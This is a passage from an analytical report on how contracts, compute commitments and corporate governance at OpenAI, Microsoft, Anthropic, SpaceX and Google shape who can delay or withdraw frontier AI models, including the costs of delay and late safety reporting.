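OpenAI has since strengthened its formal checks. In 2024 it gave a safety committee of four directors the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed, The Verge reported. In October 2025, as a condition of its restructuring, OpenAI promised California's attorney general that safety decisions would come before financial ones. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, may attend all meetings of the for-profit company's board and see its information on safety. Kolter said the agreement largely confirmed powers the committee already had, Fortune (2025) reported in November. The publicly described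 powers concern OpenAI's own decisions and do not include recalling a model from Microsoft.

### Who could declare artificial general intelligence

In the early contracts, only the exception for AGI could put a powerful model beyond Microsoft's reach. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, which people saw as possible leverage to end or change Microsoft's rights (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. Windows Central mentions claims that OpenAI planned to declare AGI based on an AI coding agent.

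A developer that wants to withhold a model must be able to stop its partners from releasing it. The exception let OpenAI do that without Microsoft's agreement. It was clumsy because the test was how much economically valuable work a model could do rather than how dangerous it was. A model could be extremely good at designing pathogens and still be unable to do most people's jobs. OpenAI would also have had a large financial interest in whether a model met that test, so Microsoft could have challenged even a sincere declaration as an attempt to escape the contract.

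In October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit), the partners rewrote the terms. OpenAI (2025) announced these changes:

- An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products would run until 2032 and would include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".
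- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft would remain the only cloud for the API until AGI, and the two companies would keep sharing revenue until the panel verified it.
- OpenAI would buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft would lose its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new compute contracts.
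- Microsoft could pursue AGI by itself or with other companies, and its stake in OpenAI became a holding of about 27%, worth $135 billion.

The limit on Microsoft's returns ended at the same time. The panel addressed the concern that a declaration could be self-interested, but the announcement did not name the panel's members or say who would choose them.

The panel also mattered for models that OpenAI never released. Under the announced terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research included models meant only for research or internal use. If OpenAI had trained a model in 2026, judged it too dangerous to sell and kept it for its own researchers, Microsoft would still have had rights to it until 2030, or until the panel verified AGI. It is unclear from the announcement whether those rights would have allowed Microsoft to offer such a model to customers.

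Once the model licence also covered AGI, declaring AGI could no longer keep a released model from Microsoft, but it still had financial consequences. Microsoft receives 20% of OpenAI's revenue from products such as ChatGPT subscriptions, according to CNBC figures cited by SiliconANGLE. If that revenue were $40 billion a year, a verified declaration would eventually have ended OpenAI's payments of $8 billion a year.

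When Amazon agreed to invest in OpenAI in February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement that the terms between them had not changed. Azure remained the exclusive cloud for OpenAI's "stateless" APIs, which keep no memory of earlier requests. Stateless requests made through a product built with Amazon would still run on Azure. The companies also confirmed that the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it were the same.

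### The end of exclusivity

The companies amended the agreement again on April 27, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud, though new products still appear first on Azure, "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft stops sharing its revenue with OpenAI. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue until 2030, up to a total limit, and these payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress.

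This made a declaration of AGI largely irrelevant between the two companies, because the payments end on a fixed date or when they reach a fixed total, and the exclusivity has already ended. The announcement does not mention the research methods, so the panel may still have a role there.

The change removes a bad incentive. OpenAI's directors can now describe a model's abilities honestly without being suspected of trying to save billions, and Microsoft has no financial reason to dispute the description. But OpenAI also loses what was left of its bargaining power. If it develops a model in 2028 that it considers too dangerous for general use, it can't exclude the model from the licence by declaring AGI. It would have to persuade Microsoft, rely on the "safety guardrails" mentioned in October 2025 if they survive in the contract, or keep the model from becoming a product. It is unclear from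 the public summary whether a licence for "models and products" covers an unreleased model.

A clause written specifically for safety would work better than the old exception did. It could let OpenAI's safety committee suspend Microsoft's right to offer a model for, say, 90 days after a specified kind of test result, with an outside expert deciding on any extension. A suspension should not change what either company pays the other, so that neither could profit from using the clause dishonestly. No public description of the partnership mentions such a clause.

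### Microsoft's own models

Microsoft has meanwhile become a model developer. The October 2025 terms allowed it to pursue AGI independently, but they capped the compute for any models it built with OpenAI's technology for that purpose until AGI was declared. The caps were far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models, so they were unlikely to hold Microsoft back for some time. In April 2026 Microsoft released its own models for tasks such as generating images and transcribing speech. By June it was building general frontier models, which *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) presented as direct competition with OpenAI.

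Microsoft's 2023 safety paper treats models differently according to who made them. OpenAI's most capable models went through the joint safety board and then Microsoft's product review. For other developers' models on its cloud, such as Meta's Llama 2, the paper describes content filters that Microsoft switched on by default. Microsoft also promised that outside experts would test any powerful models it trained itself for dangerous abilities, including in biology and cybersecurity, before release. It has since added a separate framework for frontier models.

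The main difference is that releasing an OpenAI model required people from two companies to look at the evidence, at least in principle. Microsoft can put an in-house model on sale without another company's agreement, because its product teams, data centres and model developers are all under the same management. The India test suggests that needing a second company's agreement was not much of an obstacle. But people at OpenAI noticed the missing review and objected to it, and no outside company is involved in the same way with Microsoft's own models.

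Owning a substitute also makes Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI. If Microsoft thought an OpenAI model was unsafe, it could now replace that model with its own, losing much less money than if it had nothing else to offer customers. It could also use a safety concern as an excuse to move customers to the model it earns more from.

### The four questions before and after April 2026

Before April 2026, OpenAI's tests and Microsoft's records of API customers covered most of what anyone needed to know about the risks, if the companies combined them. They could do that through the joint safety board, and Microsoft also got information from its staff inside OpenAI. None of the announcements from October 2025, February 2026 or April 2026 mentions the board. OpenAI's models are now on other clouds as well, so Microsoft sees a smaller share of their use, and the safeguards depend on arrangements with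 each provider.

OpenAI can refuse to release a new model, and its safety committee can delay one. When Azure was the only cloud offering OpenAI's API, Microsoft could also have kept a model out of other companies' software by refusing to host it. Now OpenAI can turn to Amazon or Google. Microsoft may still be able to hold up a launch, because OpenAI must launch products on Azure first unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support them. Read literally, this means that if Microsoft could host a model but refused on safety grounds, the exception would not apply and OpenAI could not launch the model elsewhere first. The companies probably didn't intend that, and the full contract may prevent it. OpenAI has no publicly disclosed right to make Microsoft take down a model it has already received.

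If OpenAI withdraws a model, its largest cost is lost sales, and it still has to buy the $250 billion of Azure services it promised. The April amendment's effect on the costs of withdrawal depends on who sells the model. Suppose OpenAI withdraws a model that earns it $1 billion a month. Each month, OpenAI loses $800 million after Microsoft's 20% share, and Microsoft's receipts fall by $200 million. Under the old terms, Microsoft would never have recovered that money. Under the new terms, if OpenAI would still reach the limit on its total payments to Microsoft before 2030, Microsoft gets the $200 million a little later, so it has less reason to object.

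Sales by Microsoft work the other way round. Before April, Microsoft shared some of its revenue from OpenAI's models with OpenAI, so both lost income if Azure dropped a model. Now Microsoft keeps all of it and bears the whole loss. OpenAI can ask for a withdrawal from Azure without giving up any direct income, but Microsoft has more to lose by agreeing. Microsoft's shareholding matters whichever company makes the sale. At the October 2025 valuation, a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost Microsoft about $13.5 billion, slightly more than it had invested. That gives Microsoft a reason to avoid both a long withdrawal and an accident that would ruin OpenAI.

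Musk's lawsuit was the largest attempt so far to make both companies pay for how they had run the partnership. Ruwitch (2026) reported that if Musk had won, they could have had to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes the judge's earlier finding of "considerable evidence" that Microsoft knew of possible wrongdoing, which was enough to send the question to a jury. The jury's verdict did not settle that question because the suit came too late. The suit also concerned promises to a donor, not injury to a user, and a donor's lawsuit is an unreliable way to enforce a safety review.

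OpenAI also answers to California's attorney general for its safety commitments, but Microsoft made no such commitments in that agreement. Regulators have looked at Microsoft's influence over OpenAI mainly as a competition matter, for instance in a UK merger review. The April announcement does not cover how the partners would divide damages if a model injured a user. Microsoft now keeps all the revenue when it sells an OpenAI model through Azure, but if the model harms a customer, OpenAI could still face a claim that it built a defective model.

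## Anthropic and its four suppliers of computing power

Anthropic rents computing power from several providers at once, whereas OpenAI began with one and spent years reducing its ties to it. The main terms of Anthropic's contracts with four of its providers, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, became public in autumn 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares on the stock market. SpaceXAI is a subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

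### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26 and amended it three times before the sale. Some figures changed between versions, so press reports disagree. Rijo noted that the minimum Anthropic must spend with Google rose from about $114.5 billion in the first version to $121.3 billion a week later. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the final prospectus kept the higher figure.

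An earlier report had put the Google deal at $200 billion over five years. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, could not tell from the filing whether that figure and the $121.3 billion cover the same agreements. The $121.3 billion excludes another $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for computing capacity that uses Google's chips, with delivery between 2028 and 2031.

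The table gives the latest published terms, taken from Lichtenberg's and Zinner's accounts and from Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026).

| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $110.0 billion | At least $121.3 billion | At least $44.9 billion | At most $120.5 billion |
| Term | May 2026 to April 2036 | April 2026 to July 2033 | November 2026 to June 2033 | Into 2029 |
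| Who may cancel | Anthropic, if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't put it right | Anthropic, if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't put it right | Anthropic, for a serious breach or for capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered | Either company, on 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |
| Limit on shareholding | 12%, which Amazon can waive | 14.99%, which Google can waive | None reported | No shareholding reported |
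| Votes | None | None | None on the shares it bought in November 2026 | No shareholding reported |
| Further financing | Up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion | Up to $10 billion | None reported | None reported |

The Amazon, Google and Microsoft contracts are take-or-pay commitments. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Amazon or Google, it pays the difference, subject to some adjustments. The published accounts describe only Anthropic's rights to cancel these three contracts, so it is unclear on what grounds a cloud provider could end them.

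Amazon's stake after the share sale, which Lichtenberg puts at 14.6%, appears to exceed its 12% limit, probably because the limit is based on a wider count of shares. The limit applies when Amazon converts loans into shares. Lichtenberg's figures imply about 13.3 billion shares in issue, while a valuation of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18 billion, presumably because the valuation includes shares that Anthropic has yet to issue. Amazon's holding is about 11% of the larger number. Converting all its loans would have taken Amazon to 23.6% of the shares in issue, but Amazon chose not to waive the limit.

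Amazon's shares carry no votes, so even a much larger stake would not give it a say over a release. The shares would generally become voting shares only if Amazon sold them to an unrelated buyer, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Any influence suppliers have over Anthropic therefore has to come from their contracts and the money they have offered.

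### Money that depends on revenue or capacity

In March 2026, Google bought $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more. Anthropic can request the extra money until December 2030 if its revenue over the previous twelve months reaches certain targets and some of its compute contracts with other companies meet certain conditions. Google can defer the part tied to revenue. In November, Google bought another $10 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the IPO, which halved the financing still available, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Amazon's $15 billion becomes available as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity.

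Nobody outside the companies can tell how demanding these conditions are, because Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets and the units of capacity in the financing agreements it published (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

A revenue target makes delaying a model more expensive only when the company is close to missing the target. Suppose the target were $60 billion over twelve months and Anthropic expected $60.5 billion. Delaying a model that would have brought in $1 billion during that period would cost Anthropic the $1 billion and also let Google postpone its funding. If Anthropic expected $70 billion, the same delay would not affect the financing. Anthropic says it has exceeded the targets so far.

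Capacity milestones don't directly penalise Anthropic for delaying a release, because it can reach them while holding a model back. They would become a problem if Anthropic responded to a danger by taking on fewer chips. They also encourage it to take on capacity that must later earn enough to cover its cost.

These conditions gave Google and Amazon more leverage before the share sale than after it. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each. It expects to keep about $117 billion after fees from this and the private sale. It already had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so Google's remaining $10 billion is about 4% of the combined amount. Zinner also points out that suppliers may have rights without having used them to pressure Anthropic.

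Anthropic's debts could affect its decisions more than these offers of money could. The chip designer Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and will accept notes, which are promises to pay later, for up to $42 billion of the rent. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". The interest compounds quarterly, so $1 billion left unpaid for five years would grow to $1.56 billion at 9% and $1.90 billion at 13%.

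Broadcom and Google have also agreed to cover part of lenders' losses on some of the equipment and data centres that Anthropic uses, according to Epoch AI, a research group. If Anthropic stopped paying its bills, Google could lose a customer, part of its investment and some of the money it has guaranteed. That gives Google a strong interest in keeping Anthropic solvent, which could make it favour either a cautious release or a quick one.

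### What a six-week delay costs

A simple way to estimate the cost of a delay is to spread each contract's minimum evenly over its term, as Sean does, and count the capacity that Anthropic pays for during the delay. The SpaceXAI contract has no comparable minimum, but Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered everything, which should be in December 2026. Anthropic can't cancel before the initial periods end in January and March.

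| Supplier | Average per year | Six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $16.5 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Amazon | $11.0 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Microsoft | $6.7 billion | $0.8 billion |
| The three minimums together | $34.2 billion | $3.9 billion |
| SpaceXAI at full capacity | $37.2 billion | $4.3 billion |
| All four | $71.4 billion | $8.2 billion |

Anthropic owed $70.7 billion on all its commitments in the twelve months after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Six weeks of that is also $8.2 billion, but the match is partly luck because the total covers more suppliers than the four in the table. Spreading the minimums evenly probably overstates the early payments, because providers deliver capacity in stages. Anthropic's actual compute and infrastructure bill in the third quarter of 2026 was $9.9 billion, or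 about $4.6 billion for six weeks.

All these figures are much higher than the true cost of delaying a training run, because Anthropic would still use most of the chips to serve customers with its existing models and run smaller experiments. Suppose the run would have used a quarter of the $8.2 billion of capacity, or about $2.1 billion. If Anthropic found equally valuable work for three-quarters of those chips, the delay would waste about $0.5 billion.

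The waste could be even smaller while compute is scarce. Anthropic said the short-term compute it bought in the third quarter cost significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. If chips set aside for training can serve customers instead, Anthropic can buy less short-term compute, and a delay might even reduce its compute bill. However, some training clusters may be poorly suited to serving customers.

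Lost sales are probably the bigger cost. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If a new model would have raised revenue by 10%, launching it six weeks late would cost about $0.8 billion, and more if customers moved to a rival in the meantime and stayed. Revenue growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes partly to stronger models from competitors.

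Withdrawing a model that customers already use is a much more expensive form of restraint, and the take-or-pay commitments matter more in this case. In the third quarter, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic about 58 cents for every dollar of revenue. As a rough guide, if Anthropic paid only for the compute it used, taking down a service that earned $1 billion would save $580 million, for a net loss of $420 million. If it had already paid for the capacity and had no other use for it, it would lose the full $1 billion.

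### The delay announced in November 2026

On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted it, and smaller-scale research would continue.

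Amodei also announced that Anthropic would not make new frontier models generally available until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The pause in releases could cost more than the training delay, because it has no fixed end date and keeps finished models from customers.

In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the 42 days. A small effect is plausible because the delay does not apply to the research that makes later models better, and Anthropic's existing models now speed up some of that research. Anthropic had warned in its November 2 filing that it might "imminently" meet its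 own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. A week later it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

The estimate is a fair criticism of the delay as a way to postpone dangerous capabilities. If the delay wasted $0.5 billion, Anthropic would have paid roughly $200 million for each day gained. But Amodei's stated reason was to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of engineers' work could help with that even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost on schedule. Whether it does depends on how Anthropic uses those weeks, which outsiders can't easily check.

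Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had made a related complaint about an earlier slowdown by Anthropic. He told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and that companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls. Rivals deciding whether to slow down too can't easily rely on a delay that a company can start, shorten or cancel at will.

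In October, Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company would not slow down on its own. The November measures show that Anthropic was willing to do at least a little without its competitors, but not how it would respond to evidence that warranted a year's delay.

### Whether the contracts discourage restraint

One reading of Anthropic's contracts is that the company cannot afford to be cautious. It owes money whether or not it has a model to sell, while its customers can leave at any time. EconoTimes reports total commitments of $900.9 billion, of which $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030. The amount due rises from $70.7 billion in the first year to an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to December 2030. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would be only $68 billion a year.

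Anthropic could probably pay for a long pause more easily in 2026 than in 2029. With about $249 billion in cash and new capital, it could cover the coming year's commitments more than three times over. By 2029 it would need much higher sales to meet its existing commitments, and those sales would have to come from new models if customers kept demanding better ones. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. That margin could also fund some restraint, but only if demand hasn't already used it up.

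On the other hand, having several suppliers can protect a developer's freedom to be cautious. If Google threatened to withhold capacity unless Anthropic released a model sooner, Anthropic would still have Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. None of the four has exclusive rights to Anthropic's models that would let it dictate a launch. Economists expect dealing with more than one supplier to give this kind of protection against hold-up. The protection is limited because moving software between chips takes time, and because all three clouds would like Anthropic to sell more through their catalogues.

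Having several suppliers doesn't reduce a developer's fixed bills. A developer that promised $110 billion to one provider and $121.3 billion to another owes both amounts. A supplier with safety concerns also can't do much by itself to stop Anthropic.

The November delay fits both readings. Anthropic delayed while its compute bills continued, so commitments of this size don't rule out a short delay. But the delay cost the company little, and Anthropic announced it ten days after receiving the money from its share sale. A better test would be a delay that threatened its ability to pay those bills.

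Some of the pressure to release may have little to do with the contracts. Amazon, Google, and Anthropic's staff and founders all gain when Anthropic's share price rises. If Anthropic owned its data centres, it would still have to repay any loans used to build them. But it would no longer pay a landlord's profit margin and could rent unused chips to others, which might make a pause cheaper. It is unclear whether the rental contracts let Anthropic resell capacity it doesn't need.

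### A rival as landlord

SpaceX is an unusual supplier because it trains its own models, called Grok, at the same site where it rents computing power to Anthropic. Anthropic announced its first deal with the company on May 6, 2026. The deal covered all of Colossus One, a data centre with more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). Anthropic had been limiting how much its customers could use Claude because it was short of compute. On the day it announced the deal, it lifted the five-hour limits for most paying subscribers.

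Two weeks later, in a prospectus quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX disclosed agreements covering Colossus One and its newer neighbour Colossus II at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion. By October the limit had risen to $120.5 billion. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay SpaceXAI more than its average minimum payments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft combined.

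The right to cancel also changed. SpaceX first said that either company could leave on 90 days' notice. Musk called the deal a "180-day lease" with 90 days' notice after that, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, and explained that SpaceX might need the compute back. SpaceX's amended prospectus then gave an initial period of only three months, followed by 90 days' notice. That totals about 180 days, which is consistent with Musk's figure if he counted the notice period as part of the lease. The later agreements run longer. If neither side can give notice until January and March 2027, they could end in roughly April and June at the earliest.

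Musk has also said that SpaceX may reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Such a provision would let a competitor judge Anthropic's safety and cut off about half of its main computing supply.

No published term gives SpaceX that right. The companies' disclosures describe the agreements' price, length and cancellation notice, but no condition about harm. Rijo's list of the 33 documents that Anthropic filed with its first prospectus includes neither the leases nor Anthropic's cloud contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, although it does include financing agreements with Amazon and Google. The unpublished contracts may contain a condition about harm, or a more ordinary clause that lets the landlord suspend a customer for illegal or abusive use.

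Without a special clause, Musk's threat would rest on the general right to cancel. SpaceX needs no reason to use that right, so nobody would have to establish that Claude had harmed anyone. Musk could decide alone, and outsiders could not easily tell whether he had acted for safety or to train Grok on the same chips, which he has already given as a reason for keeping the lease short. A clause with a defined trigger and an independent judge would be more credible. OpenAI and Microsoft made a similar arrangement when they agreed to have a panel of experts verify any claim to have reached artificial general intelligence.

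The general right would also be too slow in an emergency. Suppose SpaceX concluded on December 10, 2026 that Claude was helping people carry out serious attacks. Under the disclosed terms, Anthropic could keep using the chips until at least the following spring. SpaceX controls the building and could switch them off sooner, but it might have to pay damages for breaking the contract. Anthropic could meanwhile move its most important customers to Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Losing SpaceXAI's capacity would probably bring back the usage limits that the deal had removed, but it would not take Claude out of service.

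Cancellation on short notice also helps Anthropic, because this is the only one of the four contracts it can leave without a breach by the supplier. Suppose Anthropic decided in July 2027, after all the initial periods had ended, to stop training large models for a year. If it gave SpaceXAI notice on the first day, it would pay about $9.3 billion for three months and save $27.9 billion over the other nine. It would still owe Amazon, Google and Microsoft about $34.2 billion on the even-spread estimate.

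Returning the chips would save Anthropic money, but SpaceX could use them to train its own models, so a pause at Anthropic might speed up a competitor. Anthropic could prevent that by keeping the chips idle, which would cost billions of dollars a month. The pause would be much more effective for safety if SpaceX agreed to pause as well, or at least to keep the chips off large training runs for the same period.

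### The four questions

Anthropic is in the best position to see the risk, because it tests the models and serves customers directly. The cloud providers see part of the use. Customers who bought through their marketplaces accounted for about 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, and Anthropic acknowledges that these arrangements let the providers see its pricing and commercial terms. Neither Lichtenberg's account nor Zinner's mentions a supplier's right to receive safety test results. Even the commercial relationships are hard to trace from outside. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 ties, only four of which both sides disclosed. Akamai reported a commitment of about $11.6 billion from Anthropic, but Anthropic's prospectus does not mention Akamai.

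Anthropic's management and board decide whether to delay or withdraw a model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote for the other three. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, and that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can't vote to block a release, though they could presumably decline to offer a model in their own catalogues. SpaceXAI can take back its chips for any reason after giving notice. Large customers may also press Anthropic to remove limits on use, as the Pentagon did in a dispute over military work.

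If Anthropic delayed training or withdrew its models, it would lose mainly sales, because most of its compute bills would continue. A six-week training delay may cost it less than $1 billion, while withdrawing its main models for six weeks would cost most of the $7.8 billion it earns in that time. Amazon and Google would lose their fees on those sales, but would still collect their minimum payments as long as Anthropic could pay. They have more to lose on their Anthropic shares. At the offer price of $83, a 10% fall would cost Amazon about $16 billion and Google about $15 billion, comparable to a year of Anthropic's average minimum payments to each. A short delay is unlikely to cause such a fall by itself, but a serious accident could, so a shareholder that thinks ahead has some reason to support caution.

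Anthropic would be the first to answer for harm caused by its models, and its suppliers' non-voting shares don't make them responsible for its debts. Google and Broadcom have agreed to bear some of the losses if Anthropic fails, but their guarantees protect lenders, not people injured by its models. The published accounts of the contracts do not describe how Anthropic and its suppliers would share a damages claim.

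## Google and SpaceXAI as owners of both data centres and models

Google and SpaceXAI own the data centres where they train and run their models, so they can release a model without a compute supplier's agreement and withdraw one without breaking a supplier's contract. Any objection must come from inside the company or from outsiders who don't supply its compute. At Google, the founders of DeepMind spent years trying to secure a legal right to object.

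### DeepMind's attempt to stay independent

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind needed Google's money and computers, and its founders negotiated protections in return. 9to5Google, drawing on reporting by the magazine *1843*, describes an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that the two companies signed the year before the sale. Under the agreement, Google could not take control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own, and an ethics board would have sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind built. DeepMind declined to reveal who sat on the board, though all three founders were rumoured to be members.

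Grossman and Hart doubted that an owner could bind itself to use its control selectively, and this agreement was an attempt to make Google do so. The founders had leverage when they negotiated it because they could still refuse to sell. But once Google owned DeepMind, a board made up of DeepMind's founders would depend on Google for salaries and computers. Like the AGI exception in OpenAI's early contracts with Microsoft, the board's powers also didn't cover dangerous models that fell short of AGI.

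DeepMind's founders later asked for more independence from Google. One idea was to give DeepMind the same legal structure as a nonprofit, which could have made its directors answer to a public purpose instead of to Google's shareholders. Google rejected the request in 2021 after years of talks, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, a summary of Parmy Olson's reporting for the *Wall Street Journal*. DeepMind had little bargaining power because Google owned it and was covering its large losses.

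In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to speed up its response to ChatGPT. The combined group, Google DeepMind, builds Gemini. Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, ran it until August 2026, when he became chairman. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google did not appoint a new chief executive of DeepMind. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs daily operations from California and reports directly to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive.

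Three engineers told Fortune that DeepMind was losing some of its independence, and others feared for the "firewall" between the laboratory and its parent company (*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, 2026). A Google spokesperson disputed this and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and its research autonomy.

The engineers spoke anonymously and had other complaints, but nobody disputes the new reporting line. Research autonomy also doesn't settle who decides on releases. As chief executive, Hassabis, a founder with a Nobel Prize, could have made a release very awkward for Google by threatening to resign. He may still be able to do that as chairman, but he no longer runs the work. Some London staff have sought influence through a union drive, which they began in May 2026. Google has declined to recognise the union voluntarily and has offered talks through Britain's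 conciliation service instead.

### Who can approve or stop a Gemini release

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last revised in April, contains its rules for models that could cause severe harm. Google sets thresholds, called critical capability levels, for how much a model could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation or AI research. For example, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional severe harm.

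Before Google first releases a frontier model, its staff test how close the model is to each threshold. If the model has reached the cyber threshold, they add safeguards such as monitoring and user verification, and then try to defeat them. They estimate the remaining risk and write a safety case, a structured argument that the release is acceptably safe. The release can go ahead only after what Google calls the "appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk.

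Google doesn't identify this function in the framework, whose governance section is a single paragraph about clearly defined responsibilities and "escalation procedures". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in the newsletter Frontier Risk, considers the April revision an improvement overall but calls the governance section thin. It also criticises Google for relying on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders.

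According to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026), Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, and other reviews cover applications built on the models. Senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, also sit on an AGI Futures Council, which Google describes as complementing the launch reviews. OpenAI has publicly said that a committee of its directors can delay a release. Google has described no comparable power for Alphabet's directors, so its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could presumably overrule the forum.

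The framework covers only severe risks. If Google's testers found that Gemini sometimes overstated a safe dose, as Larch's model did, the fault would not approach any critical capability level. Google would handle it through its ordinary reviews, about which it has published less detail.

Google may also take competitors' models into account when it judges the remaining risk. Suppose flaws in Gemini's safeguards would lead to ten extra cyberattacks a year if no similar model existed. If a rival already sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, most of those attackers would use that model anyway, and Gemini might add only one attack a year. Google could then approve a release that it would have rejected if Gemini had been first.

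This calculation is reasonable for one company, because withholding Gemini would prevent only one attack, but it works badly when several companies make it. Once both models are on sale, each company can say that withdrawing its own would achieve little, although withdrawing both would prevent all the attacks.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025 without a safety report, although it had agreed at the White House in 2023 to publish reports on major new models, including their safety tests. It had made similar promises under a G7 code and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes these pledges and Google's first response, that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

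On April 3 Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, said that the release was "experimental" and that Google would publish the report when the model was ready for full production. But a few days earlier, Google had opened the model to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME.

Google published a short model card, a document describing a model and its tests, 22 days after the release. A 17-page version followed on April 28. Google had found "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. It mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

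In August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians signed the campaign group PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis*, which accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises and now has 63 signatories. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for safety reports, and to say which governments and outside testers had examined each model and when. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK government's AI Security Institute was among those that had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5.

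That reply left out the timing. Google told TIME that it gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the release. It had also shared the model with Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but TIME doesn't say when. In Seoul, Google had promised tests before deployment, with independent evaluators "as appropriate", so it could argue that a later government test broke no promise. Its silence about who the testers were is harder to defend. PauseAI argues that this was the clearest breach, because Google had promised to explain whether governments took part and didn't, even when journalists asked.

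Publishing a report late is less serious than not testing, and Google says it tested the model before release. But until the report came out, outsiders could not check the tests or the judgement based on them, while the model was already reaching the public.

Common ownership probably wasn't the cause. OpenAI, which relied heavily on Microsoft's data centres, also took 22 days to publish the safety report for its Deep Research tool, released in February 2025. Meta, which has its own data centres, published a model card for Llama 4 that safety researchers criticised as too brief. Competition to release quickly may explain all three cases better than ownership.

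### How Google documented Gemini 4

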